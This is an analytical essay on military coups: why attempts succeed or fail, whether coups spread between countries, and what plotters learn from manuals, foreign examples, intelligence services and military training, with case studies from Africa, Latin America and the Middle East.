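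*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* describes two cases from Haiti. In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard took three coast guard ships with 118 crewmen and shelled the National Palace on and off for about a day. No larger rebellion followed, so he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo, where all but one of the crew obtained asylum. Cayard had also helped plan a takeover the previous summer, when President Duvalier had a heart attack.

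In April 1989 four officers kidnapped Haiti's ruler, General Prosper Avril, as he came home from a party before dawn. They drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guards rescued him there. The plotters had offered the presidency to another general, Hérard Abraham, and their attempt collapsed when he refused. They had captured the ruler, which most failed plotters do not manage, but had not made sure that anyone would replace him.

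Rulers may have staged some of the recorded failed attempts, and a staged attempt is not evidence that plotters misjudged their chances. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks an attempt as possibly staged if the ruler is the only source of evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of arranging it to get rid of rivals.

Participants' accounts can also be unreliable about motives. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh said he typically talked to each person for about six hours and then to others who knew them. Some told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He later discovered that they had started plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier, when the situation was very different. He concluded that he could not tell what had really motivated them.

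The same doubt applies to some of the evidence for Singh's own theory. He reports that officers sometimes backed the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they wanted to spare the country a civil war. That may be true, but an officer who changed sides out of fear would have good reason to give the same explanation twenty years later. Singh could check accounts of what people did against other witnesses, but not accounts of why they did it.

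Hindsight affects outside observers as well. Anyone who knows that Chávez lost will look for faults in his message and find some. A fairer test would have people rate broadcasts from many coup attempts without knowing how each one ended, then check whether the ratings predicted the outcomes.

### First and later attempts in 35 African states

A count avoids relying on famous cases, but it can only compare a country's first attempt with its later ones. The figures below come from the successful and failed attempts in Marshall's list, which covers sub-Saharan Africa up to August 2005. They include only states that became independent after 1950 and exclude a 1974 attempt in Angola, before its independence. Thirty-five of these states had at least one attempt.

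| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's first attempt | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| Later attempts | 158 | 60 | 38% |

Later attempts succeeded slightly less often than first ones, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40 percent of the time. The count therefore gives no reason to think that first attempts are really more likely to succeed, or that plotters do better after earlier attempts in their country.

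Marshall's list omits six successful coups in these states that appear in the timeline accompanying *Coups in Africa* (Duzor and Williamson, 2023). The six exclude the 1994 killing of Rwanda's president, which is also in the timeline, because investigators disagree over who shot down his plane. Three of the six came before any attempt that Marshall records in the country: Sudan in 1958, Congo in 1960 and Swaziland in 1983. With all six added, 18 of 35 first attempts succeeded (51 percent), against 64 of 164 later ones (39 percent). The gap is wider than in Marshall's list alone but could still easily be chance. Marshall also lists a December 1965 coup in Benin under the Central African Republic, which does not affect the totals.

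Missing failures are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many there are. In mid-2011 the Center for Systemic Peace checked its later coup list against Powell and Thyne's and added some cases, so Marshall's earlier version is probably less complete. *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) lists 80 successes and 108 failed attempts in 48 sub-Saharan states, a success rate of 43 percent, compared with 39 percent in the count above. The two overall rates are fairly close, but an overlooked failure can distort the rate for first attempts more than the overall rate. If a country's real first attempt failed and went unreported, the next one is counted as the first. Since successes are hard to overlook, this error makes first attempts look more successful than they were.

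Sudan, Burundi, Sierra Leone and Togo also strongly affect the second row. They account for 42 of the 158 later attempts, and only 14 of those succeeded. Their governments had become used to fighting off coups, or their armies were too divided for any plotter to win easily.

Whether the first attempt succeeded may matter more than whether there was one. Later attempts succeeded in 40 of 92 cases (43 percent) where the first had succeeded, and in 20 of 66 (30 percent) where it had failed. This agrees with Singh's finding that plotters do better in countries where earlier plotters have won. With the six missing coups added, the rates are 42 and 33 percent, a difference that could well be chance. A lasting weakness in the government would also produce such a difference, even if later plotters had learned nothing from the first.

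### Plotters who tried again

In Marshall's list, nine people in the same 35 states appear as leaders of more than one attempt. This count excludes names that he marks as doubtful and Lesotho's General Lekhanya, who was already in power when he made his second move.

| Leader | Country | First attempt listed | Next attempt listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noé Kutuklui | Togo | Failed, 1966 | Failed, 1970 |
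| Jerry Rawlings | Ghana | Failed, May 1979 | Succeeded, June 1979 |
| François Bozizé | Central African Republic | Failed, 1982 | Succeeded, 2003 |
| Idriss Déby | Chad | Failed, 1989 | Succeeded, 1990 |
| Ansumane Mané | Guinea-Bissau | Failed, 1998 | Succeeded, 1999 |
| Christophe Soglo | Benin | Succeeded, 1963 | Succeeded, 1965 |
| Emmanuel Bodjollé | Togo | Succeeded, 1963 | Failed, 1964 |
| Alphonse Massamba-Débat | Congo-Brazzaville | Succeeded, 1963 | Failed, 1977 |
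| Mustafa Ould Salek | Mauritania | Succeeded, 1978 | Failed, 1982 |

Four of the five plotters who failed at first succeeded the next time, while only one of the four who had succeeded did so again. The individual histories don't support the conclusion that plotters learn from failure but not from success.

Other soldiers started Rawlings's second coup. Déby and Bozizé both returned from abroad with rebel armies and took power, Bozizé 21 years after his first attempt. Duzor and Williamson's timeline includes Bozizé's takeover but omits Déby's, presumably because Déby's was a rebel victory. Mané's mutiny of June 1998 grew into a civil war, and his "second attempt" was the end of that war. He tried again in November 2000 and failed. These men won because they had much more force behind them than before, and building up an army in exile takes different skills from organising a coup.

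The table includes only people who lived, stayed free or escaped, and still had followers, so Arthur could not appear in it twice. Two attempts in Comoros, in 1992 and 2000, may be a tenth case, because they seem to have had the same leader, an officer named Abdallah. Both failed. Some of the people listed may not have had practice at organising a coup. Massamba-Débat, for example, was put in office by the army in 1963 after mass protests brought down Congo's president, but he did not organise those events.

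Soglo, who headed Benin's army, is the only one of the nine in the table who succeeded both times. After his coup of 1963 he handed the government to civilians but kept his command, so in 1965 he could remove them with the same troops. Assimi Goïta did much the same in Mali after Marshall's list ends. He took power in August 2020, helped to set up a transitional government, and overthrew it in May 2021 after a cabinet reshuffle dropped two leading officers. Neither man needed to learn much from his first coup, because it left him with the means to carry out another.

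## Statistical tests of whether one coup makes another more likely

Assimi Goïta's first coup in Mali left him with the means to carry out a second nine months later. It is harder to establish whether a coup in one country can lead to one in another, though people have long suspected it. Soldiers overthrew Nigeria's government in January 1966, and others overthrew Ghana's a month later. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, the South African writer Ruth First thought that if anything made the Ghanaian coup inevitable, it was the Nigerian one.

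In Africa at that time, however, most coups would have come within two years of one in a neighbouring country even if officers had ignored foreign news. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, report that at the peak in the 1960s nearly 30 percent of African states had had a coup attempt in the previous two years. If a country has four neighbours, and each has a 30 percent chance of having had one, the chance that at least one of them did is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). To show contagion, researchers have to find more clustering than chance would produce and then rule out other reasons for it.

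### Clustering in the yearly counts

Li and Thompson (1975) ran the first systematic test on worldwide data in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*. They counted successful and failed military coups from 1946 to 1970, for the world and for selected regions, and compared the totals with three mathematical models.

The simplest model, the Poisson, describes events that happen independently and at a steady rate. Its variance, a measure of how much the count fluctuates from year to year, equals its mean. A region with an average of four coups a year would have ten or more only about once in 120 years. In the "contagious Poisson" model, each coup raises the chance of another, so some years have many coups and others none, and the variance is larger than the mean. In the third model, called Gaussian or Markovian, the number of coups in one period depends on the number in the period before.

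Li and Thompson concluded that earlier coups affected the chance of later ones elsewhere. They speculated that officers reinforced each other's behaviour through global and regional communication networks.

A cluster of coups may mean that each one encouraged the next, or only that some years and places were more prone to coups than others. The statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule faced a similar problem in 1920, when they studied accidents among munitions workers and found that a few workers had far more than their share. A first accident may have made a worker nervous and so caused a second, or some workers may have been accident-prone from the start. Both explanations can produce exactly the same distribution of counts.

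Govea and West (1981), in *Riot Contagion in Latin America, 1949-1963*, compared riots in 14 republics with the same two Poisson distributions and found evidence of contagion in six. They cautioned that "contagion" covers a variety of behavioural processes.

### Galton's problem

When the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies in 1888, Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common source, in which case they were not separate pieces of evidence. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. Researchers on coups want to detect whether plotters in one country are copying those in another, but common causes make the copying hard to identify.

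Suppose a region has ten countries, and officers in each pay no attention to coups in the others. In an ordinary year, each country has a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt. In a recession, which hits the whole region in two years out of ten, the chance is 25 percent. The region would then have nine attempts in a decade on average, five of them in the two recession years.

A researcher who doesn't know about the recessions asks whether a country is more likely to have a coup attempt in a year when at least one of the other nine countries has one.

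| | Ordinary year | Recession year | All years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt in the other nine | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| At least one attempt in the other nine | 5% | 25% | 13% |

In the last column, a coup elsewhere appears to double the risk because years with a coup elsewhere are more often recession years. No coup in the example influences any other. Li and Thompson's comparison would mislead the researcher in the same way. The region's yearly coup count has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of about 1.4, so with enough years of data the contagious Poisson model would fit better than the ordinary one.

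Researchers often look at coups elsewhere in the previous year instead, since a cause must come before its effect, but this only partly solves the problem. If the two recession years are consecutive, a country's risk is still about 10 percent after a year with a coup elsewhere and 8 percent after a year without one.

Researchers can remove the recession's influence by measuring it and comparing recession years only with each other, but this works only for shocks they know about. They can also compare countries only within the same year, which removes every shock that hit all of them equally, measured or not. However, this also removes any contagion that reached all of them at once, such as the effect of a coup that officers everywhere saw on the news.

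### Opposite results in Africa and Latin America

Regional studies have disagreed on whether a coup makes others more or less likely. Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou review them in Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021). James Lutz and Tormod Lunde found that a recent coup in Africa made coups in neighbouring countries more likely. Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán examined 106 years of Latin American data and found that a coup made coups in neighbouring countries less likely.

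A common cause could explain the African result. Many African states became independent within a few years of each other, so their governments were new, poor and weakly established at the same time. Statistical controls for income or regime type account for only part of these shared conditions.

Common causes rarely push neighbours in opposite directions, so they are a poor explanation for the Latin American result. Coups that end badly may discourage others. In 1964 officers in Gabon overthrew President Léon M'ba, by some accounts expecting the same acceptance that a coup in neighbouring Congo had received the year before. France sent troops and put M'ba back in office, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes a claim that this deterred later plotters in Gabon and other French-speaking countries. If some coups encourage officers abroad and others deter them, the average effect could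 be positive in one region and negative in another, depending on how the coups there turned out. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán's result may also be chance, since researchers who test several regions and periods will sometimes find an effect where none exists.

An average can also hide an effect that is limited to a few countries. Hill and Rothchild (1986), in *The Contagion of Political Conflict in Africa and the World*, studied political conflict in general in 1962–66 and 1971–75. They found that foreign conflict affected countries with a recent history of domestic strife, and more so if a few rival groups divided the society. If coups behave the same way, a neighbour's coup might raise the yearly risk by five points in one country in five and do nothing in the rest. A study of all countries would then show an average effect of one point, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

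### Extreme bounds analysis

Researchers disagree partly because they must each decide how long a coup's influence lasts, which countries count as connected, and what else to control for. Scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and no study can control for all of them. Gassebner and colleagues warn that this freedom to choose encourages researchers to pick, perhaps without noticing, the set-up that supports their own theory.

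Extreme bounds analysis takes away much of that freedom. Gassebner and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Put into every model the few variables that nearly all scholars accept as causes.
2. Add the variable under test.
3. Add up to three more variables from the list of other proposed causes, and estimate the model.
4. Repeat the third step with every other combination. A list of 60 variables contains 34,220 different sets of three.
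5. Examine how the estimated effect of the tested variable varies across all the models.

In the original version of extreme bounds analysis, by the economist Edward Leamer, a variable passes only if its lowest and highest plausible estimates have the same sign, so one odd model out of thousands can make it fail. A later version, by Xavier Sala-i-Martin, uses the whole distribution of estimates, and a variable typically passes if at least 95 percent of that distribution lies on one side of zero.

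Gassebner and colleagues applied the method to 66 possible causes of coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, and estimated more than three million models. Most of the 66 variables failed the test. The researchers point out that because the test is so strict, a variable that passes is probably a core cause, and one that fails may still matter.

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) argue in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that earlier studies could not separate real spread from clustering and common shocks. They test for contagion with models that give each country an exposure score, which adds up coups elsewhere, weighted by how closely the countries are connected, instead of just recording whether a neighbour had a coup. If one of a country's four neighbours has just had a coup, the country scores 0.25 when all neighbours count equally. If the weights reflect trade, and that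 neighbour accounts for 60 percent of the country's trade with the four, it scores 0.6.

Miller and colleagues ran nearly 1.2 million models, varying the weights, the time that a coup's influence was allowed to take, and the controls. The results clearly counted against coup contagion. With the same method, they found that events involving large crowds do spread. Gassebner and colleagues, summarizing the study, list these events as strikes, protests and transitions to democracy, and report that coups did not spread under any of the kinds of connection between countries that Miller and colleagues assumed.

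The method detected spread among protests, which makes its failure to detect spread among coups more informative. But protests are far more common than coups, so the method could still miss a modest effect among coups. The 1.2 million models are also not independent tests, because they all use the same few hundred coups. Running many models reduces the risk of relying on a badly chosen one, but it doesn't make up for the small number of coups.

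Miller and colleagues expected the difference, because they argue that what makes mass protest spread is unlikely to work for violence led by elites. Singh's coordination game suggests one reason. A person who sees crowds bring down a foreign government knows that his neighbours have seen the same pictures and may be thinking the same thing, and he can look for them in the main square. An officer who sees a foreign coup learns little about whether his fellow officers would join one, and it is dangerous to ask. Protesters can also act within days, while plotters may need months to recruit and then must wait for an opportunity at home. Powell and Ben Hammou summarise Miller and colleagues' view as being that plotters pay closer attention to "domestic dynamics" than to coups abroad.

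Gassebner and colleagues suggest, however, that a nearby coup could give people a focal point, a shared signal that it is time to act, as the revolutions of 1989 did in Eastern Europe. But those revolutions were mass events, and plotters who agree on a date in secret have less need for a public signal.

### A country's own past coups

The factors that did pass Gassebner and colleagues' test include slow economic growth, other political violence, and earlier coups in the same country. Political scientists call the last effect the coup trap, in which each coup makes another more likely.

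Greenwood and Yule's difficulty applies here too. Suppose that half of all countries have a 1 percent chance of a coup each year, the other half have a 15 percent chance, and no coup ever affects a later one. A country that had a coup last year would have a 14 percent chance of another this year, against 7 percent for a country that did not, because the first group consists almost entirely of high-risk countries. To address this, Gassebner and colleagues ran one set of models that compared each country only with itself at other times. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, but not of problems that last several years, such as a war or a discredited government.

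A coup at home also makes it easier for later plotters to coordinate, because officers have seen how their own colleagues behaved. A foreign coup doesn't show them this, which would help explain why researchers find that a coup makes another much more likely in the same country but has little or no effect in other countries.

*Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán, 2014) used coup reports and election data from 18 Latin American countries across the twentieth century. It found that recent coups raised the risk that a president would be overthrown, but that open political competition ended the cycle. Lehoucq's later book, *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), also emphasises the formal and informal rules of competition, but shows that democracy was not the only way out of the cycle. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions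 survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a settlement through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers built long-lasting dictatorships by purging the security forces and buying off or exiling their civilian opponents.

These escapes are hard to explain if the trap came only from permanent features such as geography or colonial history. They fit better with the idea that officers act on what they expect of each other and of politicians, since new rules can change those expectations. Alternatively, the countries may already have become more stable, and that stability may have made open competition possible.

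### The African coups since 2020

By 2018, fewer than 2 percent of African countries had had a coup attempt in the previous two years. Chin and Kirkpatrick count eleven attempts in Africa from August 2020 to November 2022, seven of them successful. Soldiers took power twice in Mali and twice in Burkina Faso, and once each in Chad, Guinea and Sudan. Attempts failed in Niger, Sudan, Guinea-Bissau, and São Tomé and Príncipe. In 2021 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an epidemic of coups.

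Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, replied that several coup-prone countries happened to have attempts in the same period, and that this was not a contagious wave. According to PRI's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), he thought these countries shared a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian.

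Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it first appears. Africa had 21 coup attempts in the 2010s by Chin and Kirkpatrick's count, or about five every 28 months. At that rate, a particular 28-month period would contain eleven or more only about 1 percent of the time. But these 28 months drew attention because they contained so many attempts, and they begin and end with one. The chance that some 28-month stretch between 2010 and 2022 would contain at least eleven is closer to one in five.

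Ben Hammou and Powell's *Coup Contagion?*, published in allAfrica in December 2025, reports eleven successful coups and five failed ones in Africa since 2020. At the pace of the 2010s, six years would have produced 12 or 13 attempts, so 16 is not unusual. The same pace would have produced only six successes, and the probability of eleven or more by chance would be about 4 percent. The counts for the 2010s and for the period since 2020 come from different lists, but they suggest that the success rate changed more than the frequency of attempts.

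This matters for the contagion argument, which holds that coups abroad encourage plotters. If plotters had learned from abroad only that the world no longer punishes coups, power would be worth more to them. According to the launch formula, that should lower the success rate, but in the model of Baker and colleagues it can raise it. Weaker governments would explain the extra successes without any foreign influence. With 16 attempts, all of this is at most suggestive.

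Chin and Kirkpatrick wrote a history of each of the eleven attempts to look for signs of foreign influence. They found little evidence that one coup had directly set off another. The countries involved were unusually poor, had had coups recently, and were struggling to consolidate democracy. Islamist insurgencies may have contributed to the coups in West Africa but not elsewhere. Singh goes further, saying that increased insurgent activity did not drive the attempts.

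Mali's officers did not need a foreign example for their coup in August 2020. It followed months of mass protest against the president and began, like the 2012 coup, with a mutiny at the Kati barracks outside the capital. The failed attempt in Niger in March 2021 shows the limits of looking for foreign influence in individual cases. An air force unit attacked the presidential palace two days before a new president's inauguration and fled after half an hour. Neither the alleged leader nor his men have made any public statement, and Chin and Kirkpatrick know of no public trial. Finding no evidence of foreign influence means little when nobody knows why the plotters acted. Chin and Kirkpatrick call their conclusions tentative.

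Ben Hammou and Powell (2025) argue that plotters pay close attention to foreign coups, especially to what happens afterwards. They point to the popularity abroad of the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso, and to the mild foreign reaction to military takeovers in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Chad in 2021. In Benin, support for army rule rose from less than 11 percent in the Afrobarometer survey that ended in 2013 to 19 percent by 2021, and is now about a third.

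Opinion in Benin could have shifted because of its neighbours' juntas or because of dissatisfaction with its own government, and it is impossible to tell which from the survey figures. Columbia University's *New Publication* (2025) summarises an article in which Ernest Harsch blames underlying weaknesses in Africa's democracies, which many countries share. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) adds that people who welcome a coup mostly want the army to remove a bad leader and then return to barracks, not stay in power as it has in Mali. Benin's coup attempt in December 2025 failed within a day, even though a third of the public favoured army rule.

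The weak international reaction is the strongest candidate for a link between these coups, and scholars who disagree about contagion agree that the reaction has been weak. Singh himself thinks that norms against coups have eroded. *Coup d'état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg 2025) blames the African Union and regional bodies for making coups worthwhile again. Whether this counts as contagion depends on why the reaction weakened. If foreign governments tolerated one coup and that emboldened officers elsewhere, the first coup raised the chance of the next. If governments had become more tolerant for another reason, such as competition among the great powers for allies, officers in many countries faced a common shock.

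The Foreign Policy Research Institute offers some evidence for the first reading. Right after Zimbabwe's 2017 coup, long before the recent wave, observers warned that inaction would embolden plotters elsewhere. A prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but nobody seems to have counted the similar warnings that proved wrong. The institute also fairly objects to Singh that lasting conditions such as poverty cannot by themselves explain why coups come in waves, though a temporary shock or chance could.

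The timing of recent African coups gives little support to the case for contagion. After Niger in July 2023 and Gabon that August, Africa had no successful coup until Madagascar's in October 2025. Guinea-Bissau's followed in November, but Dersso and Shewadeg say the sitting president staged it to avoid losing an election. If they are right, it was not an imitation of the coup in Madagascar.

### What the null result leaves open

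Miller and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against contagion in the past than in the present. Suppose each attempt exposes four neighbouring countries to its influence for a year. Powell and Thyne record 491 attempts in about 12,000 country-years, which would give roughly 1,800 exposed country-years after removing overlaps. If a coup next door raised the yearly risk from 4 to 6 percent, a standard test would detect the increase more than 90 percent of the time. If it raised the risk from 4 to 5 percent, the test would miss the increase slightly more than half the time. Strong contagion over the whole period is therefore unlikely, but weak contagion is possible.

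The data are much thinner for recent decades. The 52 attempts since 2003 would give only about 200 country-years exposed to a neighbour's coup, out of 4,000. Even if that exposure doubled the annual risk of an attempt, from 1.2 to 2.4 percent, researchers would detect the effect only about one time in five. Miller and colleagues' data also predate the African coups of the 2020s.

Researchers usually look for an effect within one to three years, which Powell and Ben Hammou argue may be far too short. Their example is Egypt, where a group of nationalist officers called the Free Officers overthrew King Farouk in 1952. Officers using the same name took power in Iraq in 1958 and in Libya in 1969, and others who admired Egypt's President Nasser overthrew Yemen's ruling imam in 1962. In their account, the later plotters waited until Nasser had become a hero across the region, especially after the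 Suez Crisis of 1956, and until they had the means to act. A test with a three-year window would find no influence from Egypt's coup on these later ones.

The shared name and Nasser's prestige suggest that the later officers were probably influenced by the Egyptian coup. But a test that looks for influence over a longer period also picks up more coincidences. A country with a 5 percent risk of a coup each year has a 58 percent chance of at least one in the 17 years that separate the Egyptian and Libyan coups. A better test would define in advance when a foreign coup becomes worth copying, such as when the junta has survived three years and won recognition abroad, and then check whether coups elsewhere follow that point rather than the original takeover.

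Rulers watch foreign coups too. If a coup next door raises the risk of another by two percentage points because it encourages plotters, and lowers it by two because the ruler strengthens his guard, the overall risk stays the same. A statistical test that correctly finds no change in the risk therefore doesn't show that the plotters ignored the coup.

Contagion tests also use only the timing of coups, so they cannot detect whether plotters copy methods from other countries. Powell and Ben Hammou thought in 2021 that plotters were probably not learning tactics from that year's coups, though plotters might have learned to expect little punishment. Iraqi and Libyan officers took the Egyptian group's name, but the dates of their coups cannot show whether they also copied how it seized power.

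## Manuals, training and interviews as evidence of what plotters learned abroad

Singh took the most direct route to finding out what plotters learn from coups abroad, and asked them.

### What West African plotters told Singh

In his 2022 essay, Singh reports that the West African officers he interviewed, all of whom had plotted and attempted coups, knew about attempts in other countries but did not consider them relevant to their calculations. They thought about conditions at home, especially the army. The eight countries that had coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 are among those with the most attempts since 1950, so plotters there could learn from their own country's past and had little need of foreign examples.

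Officers can also learn more about their colleagues from a coup at home than from one abroad. In his Democracy Paradox interview, Singh added that if the last coup at home succeeded, officers worry less that backing the next one will start a civil war.

Singh's interviews are the best evidence against the idea that plotters learn techniques from foreign coups, since they come from the plotters themselves. But Australian Outlook describes his case studies as based mainly on research in Ghana, and the attempts he studied there began in 1967, after Ghana had already had a successful coup in February 1966. Foreign examples probably matter most in countries where nobody has attempted a coup, so they should matter least in places like Ghana after 1966.

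The officers' answers were also about whether and when to act. An officer can ignore a foreign coup in making that decision and still have taken an idea from it about how to organise his own. He may not remember where the idea came from, or may prefer to present his coup as purely national. Singh himself says emulation and learning are difficult to detect from outside.

Written sources have a different bias, because the best-documented cases of borrowing will tend to be failures, even if borrowing helps coups succeed. When a coup fails, police search the plotters' homes and courts take evidence, so a record of what the plotters read may survive. Nobody searches the winners' homes, and most of what we know about them comes from memoirs and stories they told their allies. Papers that officials wrote at the time for colleagues are usually better evidence than memoirs, which are better than second-hand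 stories.

### Two manuals and their readers

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist and early Fascist, published *Technique du coup d'État* in Paris in 1931. He argued that seizing a state is a technical problem that a small trained force can solve under any political conditions. His main example was the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917. In his account, Lenin's strategy depended on the state of Russia, but Leon Trotsky's tactics, which targeted the city's technical services rather than its ministries, would have worked anywhere.

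Trotsky ridiculed Malaparte's idea that seizing power is a matter of technique in a speech in Copenhagen in 1932. He had already written, in *Lessons of October* (1924), that the October uprising was at least three-quarters decided once the Petrograd garrison resisted the government's attempt to send it away. As a Marxist he had reason to credit the soldiers, but the garrison's support was specific to Petrograd in 1917, and no reader of Malaparte could reproduce it elsewhere. Good evidence that any plotter worked from Malaparte's book is hard to find, and claims that someone did are mostly hearsay.

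The better-known manual is *Coup d'État*, which the strategist Edward Luttwak first published in 1968. In the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) counts seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. He describes a coup as a special form of politics that uses guns as an aid to persuasion, and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. This is closer to Singh's view than one might expect from a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, which treats Luttwak as the main representative of the rival view that a coup is like a battle.

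The part of the handbook about which officers might join a plot can offer only illustrations, such as tables of the career positions of an academy class in an invented "Country X" and the recruitment prospects of an unnamed battalion. A real plotter would have to identify the officers himself.

Luttwak says he has firm evidence of one early reader of his book, Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister. In August 1972 air force jets, reportedly on Oufkir's orders, fired on King Hassan II's airliner as it returned from France. The king survived, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. According to Luttwak, searchers found a heavily annotated, blood-splattered copy of the French edition on Oufkir's desk.

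Luttwak names no source for this story and has an interest in his book's notoriety, though he admits that a total failure makes a poor advertisement. Even if the story is true, the notes show only that Oufkir read the book, not that he used it to plan the coup. Firing on an airliner hardly fits the book's advice about guns. Oufkir could also have learned from an attempt on the king in his own country, by officers and cadets, which he had helped to defeat 13 months earlier.

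Luttwak adds, without citing documents, that plotters used the book in two successive coups in the Philippines. He also says he has heard of other cases "from time to time". These claims are hearsay, though a trial record or a plotter's papers could make the Philippine one much stronger.

Some of the handbook's advice may well be sound. Matthews's figures, for instance, support its concern with seizing the ruler. But officers could work this out for themselves, so a coup that fits the advice does not show that its plotters had read the handbook. Luttwak says he wanted to explore the meaning of politics in newly independent states and never meant the book as a real do-it-yourself manual.

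### The Free Officers and their imitators

Egypt's 1952 coup had more open imitators than either book. They included plotters in Iraq, Yemen and Libya, and the officers who admired Nasser and took power in Sudan in 1969.

Egypt's Free Officers were a secret network of mostly middle-ranking officers, many of whom had known each other since the military academy. They put forward a respected general, Muhammad Naguib, as their leader, and after the coup they governed through a Revolutionary Command Council. Gaddafi's circle in Libya adopted a version of the name and gave its ruling council the same title. The junior officers behind the Yemeni coup persuaded a more senior man, Abdullah al-Sallal, to lead them.

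The names are public record and show at least that the later officers admired the Egyptians. The evidence about planning is weaker. Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian editor close to Nasser, went to Libya within days of the 1969 coup. In his memoir *The Road to Ramadan* (1975), he wrote that the coup's leaders told him they had made their revolution for Nasser. But he was writing years later, and the young Libyans had good reason to flatter Nasser because they needed Egypt's protection.

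A shared method is weaker evidence of copying than a shared name. Recruiting a general is an obvious way for junior officers anywhere to gain credibility, so the organisers of Ghana's 1966 coup, who put the retired General Ankrah in office, need not have got the idea from Egypt's Free Officers. Two groups are much less likely to have chosen the name "Free Officers" independently.

Local circumstances decided these coups. Egypt's officers moved early because they had learned that the king was about to act against them. In Iraq, the government ordered troops to Jordan by a route that passed Baghdad, and the plotters commanded some of them. Libya's King Idris was abroad for medical treatment. Iraqi officers also departed from the Egyptian model. Egypt's plotters had let King Farouk sail into exile, but Iraqi soldiers killed their king, and the new leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, refused to set up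 a ruling council of officers like Egypt's.

Egypt's coup was a poor guide to what would happen in Yemen. Whoever held Cairo controlled most of Egypt, but Yemen's imam drew much of his support from tribes in the mountains. The plotters took the capital and announced that the imam was dead, but he had escaped, and he raised the northern tribes against them. The war lasted until 1970 and drew in tens of thousands of Egyptian soldiers. The coup succeeded by the seven-day rule, and perhaps imitated Egypt's well, but it did not give the plotters control of the country.

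### Foreign services as advisers

Foreign intelligence officers can pass on experience in person, and Iran in 1953 is the best-documented case. Donald Wilber, who helped plan the operation for the CIA, wrote an internal history of it in 1954, which the New York Times published in 2000. The US State Department released more records in 2017. Wilber describes American and British officers drafting the plan outside Iran. A CIA officer then worked on the military part with Iranian colonels, who knew the army and its commanders. Wilber had reason to exaggerate his agency's role, but he was writing for colleagues within months of the event.

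The foreign planners' detailed scheme failed on the night of 15 August. Mosaddeq had been warned, and his guards arrested the officer who brought the shah's order dismissing him. The shah fled the country. Four days later, crowds and army units in Tehran overthrew Mosaddeq. Historians still argue about how much the CIA and its Iranian agents had to do with those crowds, but the coup succeeded only after Iranians and the few Americans on the spot had improvised.

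Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the operation in Tehran, says in his memoir *Countercoup* (1979) that he warned Washington such an operation would work again only where the people and the army wanted what the CIA wanted. The memoir is unreliable in places, and Roosevelt may have made himself look wiser in hindsight, but the advice fits the events.

Sponsors may help plotters in ways other than teaching technique. The generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam in 1963 told the Americans little about their plan until shortly before they acted. According to the US Senate's 1975 inquiry, they wanted an assurance that Washington would not obstruct them and would continue its aid. Lucien Conein, the CIA's contact man, brought them money on the day of the coup. In the launch formula, this support made success more valuable and perhaps more likely, but it did not teach the generals how to stage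 a coup.

### The dispute over military training

Far more officers attend foreign military courses than meet foreign spies. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) uses data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 to test whether American training raises the risk of coups. It measures training mainly by the number of students in International Military Education and Training (IMET), a US programme that pays for foreign officers to attend American military courses. The courses last from a few weeks to a year and include teaching on human rights and civilian control.

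Countries that received no IMET training had a coup attempt involving the military in 2.7 percent of years, compared with 5.3 percent for those that received some. When Savage and Caverley controlled for wealth, growth, regime type, civil war, other aid, the time since the last coup and other factors, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of students still roughly doubled the predicted risk. For the average case, the risk rose from 1 to 2 percent a year, according to Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states*.

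They argue that a ruler who receives money or weapons can shift his own funds into coup-proofing, whereas the skills gained through training belong to the officers. Training also gives officers prestige, a network of trusted classmates and powerful friends abroad. Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, wore a US Marine Corps pin. Officers trained in Germany carried out Guinea's 2008 coup and spoke German among themselves. In the data, other American military aid had no clear effect on coups, and training had no effect on coup attempts that didn't involve the military.

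Better technique could produce this result by making more plots promising enough to launch. In Savage and Caverley's estimates, successful coups rose by about 150 percent and attempts roughly doubled. Those figures would raise a success rate of 50 percent to about 62 percent (50 × 2.5 / 2), but this calculation is very rough because the estimates come from separate models that may not use the same measure of training. Prestige, trust among classmates or a lower risk of punishment would also lead to more attempts, even if nobody had learned a better way to stage a coup.

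Singh replies that later studies of a wider range of American programmes, including a 2018 RAND report on Africa, found no link between the amount of training and coup attempts. He also expects some coup leaders to have had American training, because 34 American programmes taught 2.4 million foreign soldiers between 1999 and 2016, some in courses that lasted only days and covered a single technical subject.

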